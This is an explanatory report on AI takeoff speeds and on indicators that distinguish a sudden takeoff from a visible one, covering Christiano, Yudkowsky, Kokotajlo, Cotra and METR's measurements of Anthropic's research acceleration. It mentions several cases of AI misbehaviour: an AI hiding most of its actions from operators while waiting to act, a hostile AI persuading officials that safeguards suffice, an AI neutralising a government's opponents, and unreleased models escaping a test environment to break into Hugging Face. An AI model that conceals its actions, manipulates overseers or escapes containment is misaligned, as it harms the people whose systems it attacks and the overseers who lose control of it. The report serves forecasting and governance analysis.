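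Davidson's model assumes that progress will be smooth, so it cannot show that it will be. It also leaves out data shortages and the delays between developing an AI system and using it, and its figure for the distance is little more than an informed guess. Some inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles about once a year, while Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which would shorten the time needed to cross the distance if nothing else changed.

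### Overhang and deployment

One reason for the short times in Davidson's model is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or capability that a single change can release. If powerful AI is easy to train, developers will reach the 20% mark while the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's AI chips. A developer could then make much of the remaining progress by buying or renting more existing chips, without waiting for better ones.

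The chips that could run 20 million AI researchers are an overhang too. They run other workloads today, but they would become a research workforce once a good enough model existed. A company with 3,000 human researchers that tripled its staff every year would need more than six years to reach three million. With AI, the company instead trains one researcher and runs as many copies as its chips allow.

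A finished model may also be able to do far more than anyone has yet got it to do. Better tools or a short period of extra training can bring out this capability without a full new training run, and every copy of the model can have it at once.

These chips are already in use, so a company that moves them to research gives up revenue from the customers who were using them or cancels other experiments. But OpenAI increased the share of its research computing power used for AI coding 100-fold, admittedly from a low base, which suggests that companies move quickly when they expect a return.

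Competition gives AI companies a reason to let their own researchers use new models before testing is complete. Chan and colleagues observe that automating AI research would be a major advantage in the AI industry. A company that withheld its best new model from its researchers for six months of testing would fall behind a rival that did not, and the rival's lead would grow if its model was helping to build the next one.

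Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies. It applies mainly to a second, slower feedback loop that runs through the economy, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. This loop depends on customers such as hospitals, banks and law firms, and on people accepting data centres near their homes. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

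Slow adoption of AI by the rest of the economy would hold back an AI company's own research mainly if experiments needed ever more computing power, because the company would then depend on customers and investors to pay for the chips.

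## Sudden takeoff and visible takeoff

An AI company that can speed up its own research without first winning more customers could get far into a takeoff before anyone outside noticed. Whether outsiders would notice depends on more than speed. The terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff usually combine three properties that can vary separately. Duration is how long the takeoff lasts. A takeoff is continuous if AI passes through every intermediate level of capability, however quickly. It is visible if AI has large effects that outsiders can observe before the decisive stage, when AI becomes powerful enough to transform or control the world's course.

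Any two of these properties can come apart, in either direction.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| Brief but continuous | Capability doubles every two weeks for 20 weeks, a 1,024-fold rise without a jump |
| Long but with a jump | AI improves slowly for ten years, leaps overnight from the level of a trainee to that of an expert, then improves slowly for ten more |
| Continuous but hidden | A company's models get slightly better every week, and only its own staff use them |
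| Visible despite a jump | A developer releases a far better model on the day it discovers it, and people use it widely for years before the decisive stage |
| Brief but visible | The takeoff lasts 12 months, and AI changes most people's jobs in the first six |
| Long but hidden | A government builds powerful AI in a secret programme that lasts eight years |

The Manhattan Project comes close to the last row. It lasted about three years and employed more than 100,000 people, yet most of the world learned of it only when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a brief but continuous takeoff to Mount Everest, where neighbouring points are always at nearly the same height but skiing down would still be very dangerous.

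### What people mean by slow and fast

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a forum post, lists about a dozen competing definitions. "Hard takeoff" usually means that a single AI system quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it, and "soft takeoff" can mean anything else. The economist Robin Hanson rejects the single-system picture, so people often group him with those who expect a slow takeoff, although he thinks AI could make the world economy double within months.

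Other writers call a takeoff continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress. Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, measures departures from such a trend in years. If an index has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model scores 28 points above the trend, the discontinuity is two years. Whether a takeoff counts as continuous depends heavily on which period one extrapolates from. Anyone who extrapolated from the technological progress of the 1700s would have badly underestimated that of the 1800s, even though factories and railways spread without any sudden leap.

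The order of events matters most for institutions. A takeoff is sudden if its decisive stage comes before AI has had large effects that outsiders can observe, and visible if those effects come first. A sudden takeoff may therefore take longer than a visible one, years rather than months.

The best-known classification, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses only the time from AI of roughly human level to AI vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. He chose these classes because they differ in how much chance people have to respond. In a slow takeoff, governments could react and developers could test each more powerful system before building the next. In a moderate one, people would have some chance to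 respond but little time to analyse the situation or try different approaches. In a fast one, they would depend almost entirely on what they had already prepared.

Nearly every recent numerical estimate is in the moderate class, which makes the class less useful than it was in 2014. It includes the three-year median in Davidson's model and the 18-month takeoff that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI, takes from the AI Futures Project. The 18-month estimate assumes that companies go at full speed, and it runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Neither estimate uses Bostrom's start and end points. A moderate takeoff could also last three months or eight years, and the EU's 44-month response to general-purpose models would come far too late in a three-month takeoff but in good time in an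 eight-year one. Bostrom's measure of takeoff excludes everything that happens before AI reaches human level, which is when most of the visible effects would have to occur to serve as a warning.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test in 2018 that is about order. In a slow takeoff, by his definition, world output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (An eight-year doubling would likewise come before the first two-year doubling, and so on.)

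A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate for the world economy, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a sudden one. There would be four years of extraordinary growth, obvious even to non-specialists, before growth became faster still.

Daniel Kokotajlo, in research for AI Impacts, checked whether the world economy had ever failed a test of this kind. For each period in which estimated world output doubled, he looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. He found two apparent failures. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and there is no record of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. Before agriculture, output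 had grown so slowly that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

All growth in the past 5,000 years, including the Industrial Revolution, has passed the test. This is only modest support for expecting a slow takeoff, because the estimates for prehistory are little better than guesses, and the adoption of farming, the one transition that changed human life as much as AI might, may have failed the test.

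### An economy in two parts

A smooth process can fail Christiano's test, as a simple economy shows. Suppose ordinary output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, AI output starts at 1, and total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | Ordinary output | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, growing tenfold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 106 | 10 | 113 |
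| 2 | 106 | 9 | 115 | 100 | 206 |
| 3 | 109 | 27 | 136 | 1,000 | 1,109 |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 194 | – | – |
| 5 | 116 | 243 | 359 | – | – |
| 6 | 119 | 729 | 848 | – | – |

If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins about 4.3 years in, when total output is 224. Four years earlier, total output was 102. It has already slightly more than doubled over those four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff.

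If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins after 1.1 years, when the total is 116. Even if AI output had been growing at that rate for years beforehand, the total would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before that doubling began. The economy therefore fails the test, even though AI output and the rest of the economy both grow smoothly.

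The boundary between sudden and visible takeoff is where AI output grows about 3.2-fold a year. The starting level of AI output doesn't affect which kind of takeoff occurs. Starting at 0.1 instead of 1 would only delay the whole sequence.

In the tenfold case, total output grows by 12% in the first year, 82% in the second and more than fivefold in the third. AI output, measured separately, grows tenfold every year from the beginning. Whether this takeoff surprises people therefore depends partly on which figures they collect.

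Adding the two parts leaves out any gains from people and AI making each other more productive. If there are such gains, total output rises earlier and the economy is more likely to pass. In 2018 Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at 30%. He later raised this to 40 or 50%, but he thought most of those cases would fall close to the boundary.

### Would weaker AI transform the world first?

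Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the world before anyone built a system capable of taking it over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and for many years the main advocate of the opposite view, went through this argument section by section before the two debated it (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Yudkowsky thought AI could take over without first having much effect on the economy, and he expected economic growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

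Christiano and Yudkowsky agree about more than the tone of their debate suggests. Christiano starts from the claim that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks it proves very little. He argues that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a reactor that almost could, and that the Wright brothers' earlier machines were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He therefore grants that the technology develops continuously but disputes Christiano's next step, that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect on the world.

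Yudkowsky objects to that step, arguing that effects can depend on thresholds even when the technology has none. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to behave well and wait to act until it can hide everything. He also asks where to find a predecessor of Bitcoin that came a year earlier, with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Christiano replies that if systems could go straight from useless to world-changing, some AI products should also go straight from nothing to $100 billion a year, and he sees no sign of that.

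Christiano and Yudkowsky used coding assistants as a test case, since OpenAI had just released Codex. Christiano predicted that poor assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that these would speed up programming considerably before anything decisive happened. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Assistants did improve through many versions, as METR's time horizons show. That counts in Christiano's favor because he had committed to a prediction and Yudkowsky had not. But Demirer and colleagues found that the developers they studied increased their software releases far less than their code output, which fits Yudkowsky's doubt that better AI brings equally large effects.

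#### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considers the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument against his view. The two species have very similar brains, yet humans have built spaceships and chimpanzees have not come close. He answers that evolution did not select either species for the ability to do science, so that ability could appear suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as possible, and progress tends to be smoother on whatever people are trying to improve.

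Yudkowsky argues that, regardless of what evolution selected for, the human case shows that a small change to a mind can make it far more general, so such changes exist for AI developers to find too. This establishes that a jump is possible, but not that developers would make it without first building useful systems, and they have built several since 2021. Yudkowsky did allow for this, saying that he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big business without becoming fully general.

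#### Money and neglected ideas

Christiano's confidence rests partly on economics. If $1 billion would train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have spent half as much on an AI that transformed it, and earned enormous profits. With trillions of dollars invested, companies would already have taken the easy gains, and no competitor could come from far behind with a huge advance. Christiano accepts that sudden advances happen in fields that have received little investment. He explains DeepMind's success at Go as the result of a large laboratory entering a field that individual programmers had led.

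Yudkowsky thinks this describes an unusually well-organised world. In practice, inventors often find something important just outside the areas where everyone else is investing, as the Wright brothers did. A trillion dollars spent on AI would not prevent somebody from spending a billion on a neglected method before anyone else had spent a tenth of that, although the size of the industry does make this less likely, since more people are looking.

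#### Mediocre self-improvement

Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with the reactor example again. If each neutron produces on average 0.999 new ones, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out, but if each produces 1.001, the number grows without limit. The feedback condition of Cunningham and colleagues has the same kind of threshold at one.

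Growth past a threshold can still be slow. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, their number takes 693 generations to double. That can take about a minute in a reactor, but it would take 173 years for AI if each generation required a three-month training run. An AI feedback loop would have to get well past its threshold, or run much faster, before growth became explosive. This supports Christiano's picture, in which AI overtakes human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and the time it takes to double the speed of research then shrinks from about a year to six months and then to three. How quickly the loop would get past its threshold is a separate question, and neither of them had data on it.

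#### Regulation

Yudkowsky attributes the missing economic effects largely to regulation. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time goes into getting permission to sell it. A company with world-ending AI could also use it to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. Christiano doubts that every government would forbid the things AI could help produce in large quantities, including factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips.

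On this point, the evidence since 2021 fits Yudkowsky's view better, since AI has changed most firms' earnings very little. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar premise but conclude that institutions will have time to adapt, while Yudkowsky concludes that little will be visible until it is too late. They reach different conclusions because they disagree about whether a dangerous AI would need cooperation from people and firms in the wider economy.

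#### What would settle it

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano suggested a year in which world output grows by 10% before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly due to AI, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast. When Christiano asked for a sign that would favour a sudden takeoff, Yudkowsky could offer only one that might appear perhaps six months before the end. Evidence for a visible takeoff can therefore arrive years ahead, but decisive evidence for a sudden one arrives too late to be of much use. The absence of an economic boom does little to distinguish the two views, because both men expect no boom at first.

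### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that world output is the wrong thing to watch, even if Christiano is right about how AI will develop. He thinks the moment that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match. Cost is one reason they might arrive at different times. To speed up the whole economy, AI probably has to do ordinary jobs more cheaply than people do. A single system that costs $1 million a day to run would be useless for that, but it might be worth the money as an adviser to a political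 faction.

At the start, a hostile AI might only need to persuade officials that the existing safeguards were good enough, rather than seize power. Some respected experts would already be saying the same thing. People could also bring about the point of no return with weaker AI, for example if a government or company that dismissed the risks used its best systems to win the argument about them. Rival powers might hoard their AI instead of selling it, so the economy would hardly grow even as AI became more capable.

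Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and it would have been very hard for anyone else to reverse this. Yet world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already high by historical standards by 1700. Kokotajlo replied that he had chosen 1700 because that was when the acceleration first became apparent, and that the point of no return had passed by then. The example shows that a lasting shift of power can precede a boom. Kokotajlo says that it is far from a perfect match for AI and that people could choose other examples.

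He also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test could mislead. In the first, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI so large that each hour of its thought costs $10,000. The AI soon neutralises the government's opponents but is too expensive to change the economy much, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one, which counts as a slow takeoff under the test. In the second, profitable AI products and smaller accidents have already alarmed everybody, but new technology takes years to spread, and the point of no return passes during those years. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300%, so the takeoff counts as fast.

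Christiano was not persuaded, because he expected AI products to go from design to wide use so quickly that they would affect growth before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo's argument holds even if Christiano is right in some cases, as long as growth and danger are only loosely linked, as they seem to be. It is weaker as an argument for a sudden takeoff, because in Kokotajlo's second scenario the public sees the danger coming, though not in the growth figures.

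Kokotajlo would judge how slow a takeoff is by conditions before the point of no return rather than by growth: whether smaller failures come first, whether the AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions are closer to what a government would want to know, but two observers could easily disagree about every one of them. Christiano designed his test to prevent that kind of disagreement.

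### Years of physical progress per year

Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, proposes a different measure. She starts with the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over the last 20 years, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make in each calendar year.

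On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes in that time, then advances by centuries within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself so dramatically until machines have also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Progress in physical technology therefore speeds up noticeably before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Many sceptics expect neither, and think AI might make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

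Cotra notes that a graph of AI capability would rise smoothly throughout. She prefers to graph physical technology because it better shows how the takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. That also makes the graph less useful as a warning. If the fast view is right, the line stays nearly flat until AI is already superhuman, so a government watching only this line would conclude that little was happening.

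The yardstick also depends on how hard the technologies are to develop, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), written partly in reply to Cotra, finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very rapidly after automating AI research, but is less sure that many brilliant AI workers could then develop nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft in a year or two. Epoch AI wants researchers to pick one technology, state what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and work out how long development would take. It knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could build and found that it could double in size within weeks.

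Experiments may limit the speed of a takeoff more than intelligence does. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models how agents of different intelligence search for useful discoveries. When the remaining discoveries are easy, an agent that guesses at random soon finds them too, and the gain from intelligence shrinks to 1.8-fold. Intelligence helps far more when there are many possibilities and the results are noisy, but then even a superintelligent agent has to test many ideas, and physical tests take time. The paper concludes that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff through physical inventions has to explain how the tests could be done so quickly.

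That demand is fair and makes Cotra's fastest scenario less likely, but it does not apply to every dangerous route. An AI that gained power through hacking or persuasion would need few new physical inventions, and Cotra's measure would not detect it at all.

### Visible to whom

A takeoff that is hidden from the public may be visible to a few hundred engineers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) allows for the possibility that AI capabilities could grow rapidly inside laboratories while the economy changes little. People who expect a gradual takeoff usually think economic change will follow capabilities closely. Others think it could lag far behind, in which case outsiders would not see the takeoff until companies chose to deploy their systems.

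Companies already use their best models before the public hears of them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got access to an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the card 42 days later, on 7 April. A leak could have ended the secrecy before this official announcement, but the capability must have existed for some time before 24 February, since the model had to pass a review first.

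The dates for GPT-6 Astra are less exact. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced the model internally "weeks before launch", with no exact day given, and launched it on 3 September. Outsiders had to wait those weeks to use the model, though people can learn that a model exists before they can use it. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

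A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore a month or two, based on one well-dated case and one vague one. Both cases involve models that the companies chose to announce. Any model a company kept entirely to itself would be missing, so the true average could be longer.

At the present pace, this delay hides fairly little. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in 42 days. If progress were ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, capability would grow 14-fold in that time, and the public would see a model far behind the one in the laboratory. The delay also matters more if the takeoff is short, because 42 days is about a twelfth of 18 months but most of two months.

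Companies may also lengthen the delay deliberately. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20% expected public release. A company may gain more from using such a model privately to speed up its own research than from selling it. Commercial pressure, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting all work against secrecy. A company might also sell a weaker version and keep the full one, so the public would see regular new products without knowing how far ahead the company was.

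Insiders can also misjudge what they see. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces a passage saying that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview "quite broadly", often with less human involvement than earlier models. In the first weeks, some of them reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* recounts that Anthropic investigated these claims and found that they did not hold up. If the reports had been true, outsiders could not have checked them for another month.

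Occasionally outsiders see the effects of an AI system before its developer knows the system caused them. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

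## Indicators for telling the two apart

A government that expects a visible takeoff can plan to react to its effects, while one that expects a sudden takeoff has to act before there are any. Indicators of which kind is more likely would therefore help. To be useful, an indicator must give different readings for a sudden takeoff and a visible one. Its lead time, the period from its signal to the decisive stage, must also exceed the response time of whoever will act on it.

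### Discrimination and lead time

Growth statistics discriminate less than one might expect. Suppose that calm growth figures have a 90% chance of appearing ahead of a sudden takeoff, because AI would have few outside effects until late. Ahead of a visible takeoff, suppose the chance is 50%, because the boom might not have started yet. Someone who thinks the two kinds equally likely and then sees calm figures should put the probability of a sudden takeoff at

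0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%.

A boom would be more informative. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a boom is 10% before a sudden takeoff and 50% before a visible one, so seeing one would lower the probability of a sudden takeoff from 50% to 17%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances. Calm figures have a ratio of 1.8, and moving an even belief to 90% takes a ratio of nine. Five calm quarters in a row would be enough if each were independent evidence, with a combined ratio of about 19 (1.8⁵), but they are not, because whatever keeps growth calm in one quarter will probably do the same in the next.

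Whether a lead time is long enough depends on who is responding. Nine months' notice would have been too short for the EU, which needed 44 months for its rules on general-purpose models, or for California, which needed 12 for SB 53. It would be plenty for a developer that can stop a training run the same day. Any delay in publishing the figure shortens the nine months. With a good indicator, though, detection is already done, so only agreement, decision and implementation have to fit into the remaining time.

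Indicators that appear early tend not to distinguish a sudden takeoff from a gradual one. Heavy investment in data centres, for example, comes years ahead but would precede either kind. Signs specific to a sudden takeoff, such as the one Yudkowsky offered Christiano, tend to appear only in the last few months before it.

### Economic signs

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a point after which growth rises rapidly because ever faster improvements in information technology and AI spread through the economy. His six tests were whether firms can easily replace labour with capital, and whether each of the following is rising: productivity growth, capital's share of income, the ratio of capital to output, the share of computers and software in the capital stock, and the amount of productivity growth missing from the standard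 accounts. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *Tracking the economic singularity*, uses three of these tests for its monthly Takeoff Tracker: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It left out the ease of replacing labour and the unrecorded productivity because nobody has reliable, regular figures for them. It also omitted the ratio of capital to output because it thinks the ratio would eventually fall in a takeoff, whereas Nordhaus looked for a rise. The lab added other series, including output growth, interest rates and energy use, for a total of 12.

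For each series, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many histories in which the series has stayed level since 2010 apart from its usual ups and downs. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. A reading in the bottom fifth of the simulated values counts as evidence against takeoff.

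In June 2026, seven of the 12 indicators were neutral, including output growth, both measures of productivity growth and total energy consumption. The three that gave mild evidence were electricity generation, computing equipment as a share of all equipment, and software as a share of software and research. The two that gave strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in all business assets. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

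Both strong readings are weaker evidence than the label suggests. The lab describes each as the continuation of a historical upward trend. Because it compares every series with a flat line from 2010, a series that was rising long before ChatGPT and kept rising can end up in the strong class. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards persistence as evidence. But a trend that predates modern AI is almost equally likely to continue under a sudden takeoff, a visible one or none at all. If nothing had changed, chance alone would put about two of 12 series in the mild class and sometimes one in the strong class, so the June count is not far above noise.

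The most specific of the neutral series measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up paying for capital instead of labour, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any human work. On the slow view that Cotra describes, machines have to take over physical production first, so this share should climb well before the decisive stage, but it was flat or slightly falling.

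Interest rates could give the earliest notice because they depend on what people expect. Somebody who expects to be much richer soon has little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. The lab uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which was high in June but not clearly outside its historical range. Rates would rise whether investors expected a sudden takeoff or a visible one, and they would also rise if people stopped saving because they feared a catastrophe.

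The lab chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, which are more speculative. It averages each series over a year, so six months after a lasting jump in growth, the average would show only half of it. Such measures might give years of warning of a visible takeoff, but they would give no warning of a sudden one.

AI companies' revenue registers change earlier than national statistics do. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in part of 2026. A changing mix of companies can produce this pattern even if no company's growth rate rises. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a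 year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for most of the total.

Revenue distinguishes the two somewhat better than national growth does, because paying customers use AI where others can see the effects. High sales therefore favour a visible takeoff, but only slightly, because AI revenue is already growing faster than the 3.2-fold rate above which the two-part economy described earlier fails Christiano's test. If a company bought ever more chips while withdrawing its best models from sale, that would be evidence against a visible takeoff.

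### Metrics for research automation

A feedback loop in AI research would affect the AI companies before it affected the economy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking such a loop, and rates most of them by how easily companies could collect the data and how sensitive they would consider that data. The table lists six of the metrics.

| Metric | How it can mislead | Sensitivity |
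|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Tests are tidier than real research | Low |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Estimates are subjective and shift as people get used to the tools | Low |
| How researchers divide their time, recorded by software | A change in company priorities can look like automation | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Numbers may not fall until automation is nearly complete | Moderate to high |
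| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | The systems may hide their attempts | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may play down how far they relied on AI | High |

Companies will most readily publish the least informative figures. Benchmark scores are already public and help with marketing, but they cannot show how far away full automation is. A survey on whether AI recommended a training run, and whether anyone checked the recommendation, would reveal much more about control over research, but it would also expose a company's strategy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* therefore recommends that governments build confidential reporting systems, perhaps with industry-wide totals, for high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, computing use and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

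Headcount would probably fall too late to give any warning. People become more valuable as long as some step still needs them, so a company might keep hiring until AI could do the last step. The way a company divides its computing power could change earlier, because one that relies on AIs to do research has to run them on chips it might otherwise use for something else. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of its computing power devoted to AI coding is a signal of this kind.

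The metrics work better together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

None of these metrics distinguishes well between a sudden and a visible takeoff, since AI would take over research before either. Comparing the metrics with conditions outside the companies would help. Suppose, for illustration, that fast acceleration inside the companies combined with small effects outside has a 70% chance of appearing before a sudden takeoff and a 20% chance before a visible one. Someone who thought the two equally likely would then raise the probability of a sudden takeoff to 78% after seeing this combination, compared with 64% after seeing the calm growth figures alone.

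### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic has published more of this kind of data than most companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by its own models. Benjamin Todd extrapolated this data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. An extrapolation from so few months could easily be wrong in either direction, but if it is roughly right, the index gives about a year's notice of full automation, which is as long as California spent on SB 53.

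Anthropic's safety policy also sets an early warning threshold at a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading measures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

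In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. No measurement of research speed is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible but would have given readers the wrong idea, which a published range would have avoided.

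METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside measurement so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

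When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise is not real and the doubling has probably not happened. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that its scores follow actual ability more closely.

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but less sure about bottlenecks. It saw no sign of one that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times as more data came in.

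*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the company's redactions to METR's report. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other developers is reasonable, but it would not apply to a confidential report to a government.

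The acceleration dates from around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. In the roughly 13 months that outsiders waited for an independent figure, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace. Because the threshold requires a doubled pace to be "sustained", outsiders would have to wait longer still, and another six months of waiting would allow another year's worth of progress.

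### Naam's objection

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argues that people confuse the level of automation with the rate of progress. AI could go from doing a tenth of a company's research to doing nine tenths of it without speeding up the results, if the remaining tenth limits the overall pace or if new ideas get harder to find at the same time. Only a rising rate of progress would be evidence of a strong feedback loop, and Naam does not see one.

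Naam's evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes and was no higher in July than over the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

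Part of this is now out of date. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October, which is hard to reconcile with a flat line unless the mix of tasks changed a lot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that someone looking only at released models could see one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the newest of them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

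A more basic problem is that Naam measures what AI does alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with little fully autonomous work so far. A model that needs a correction every 15 minutes can still let a researcher finish in a day what used to take two. The pace of research can therefore double even if AI can work unaided only for short periods, although such short periods are good evidence that nobody is close to removing people from the work.

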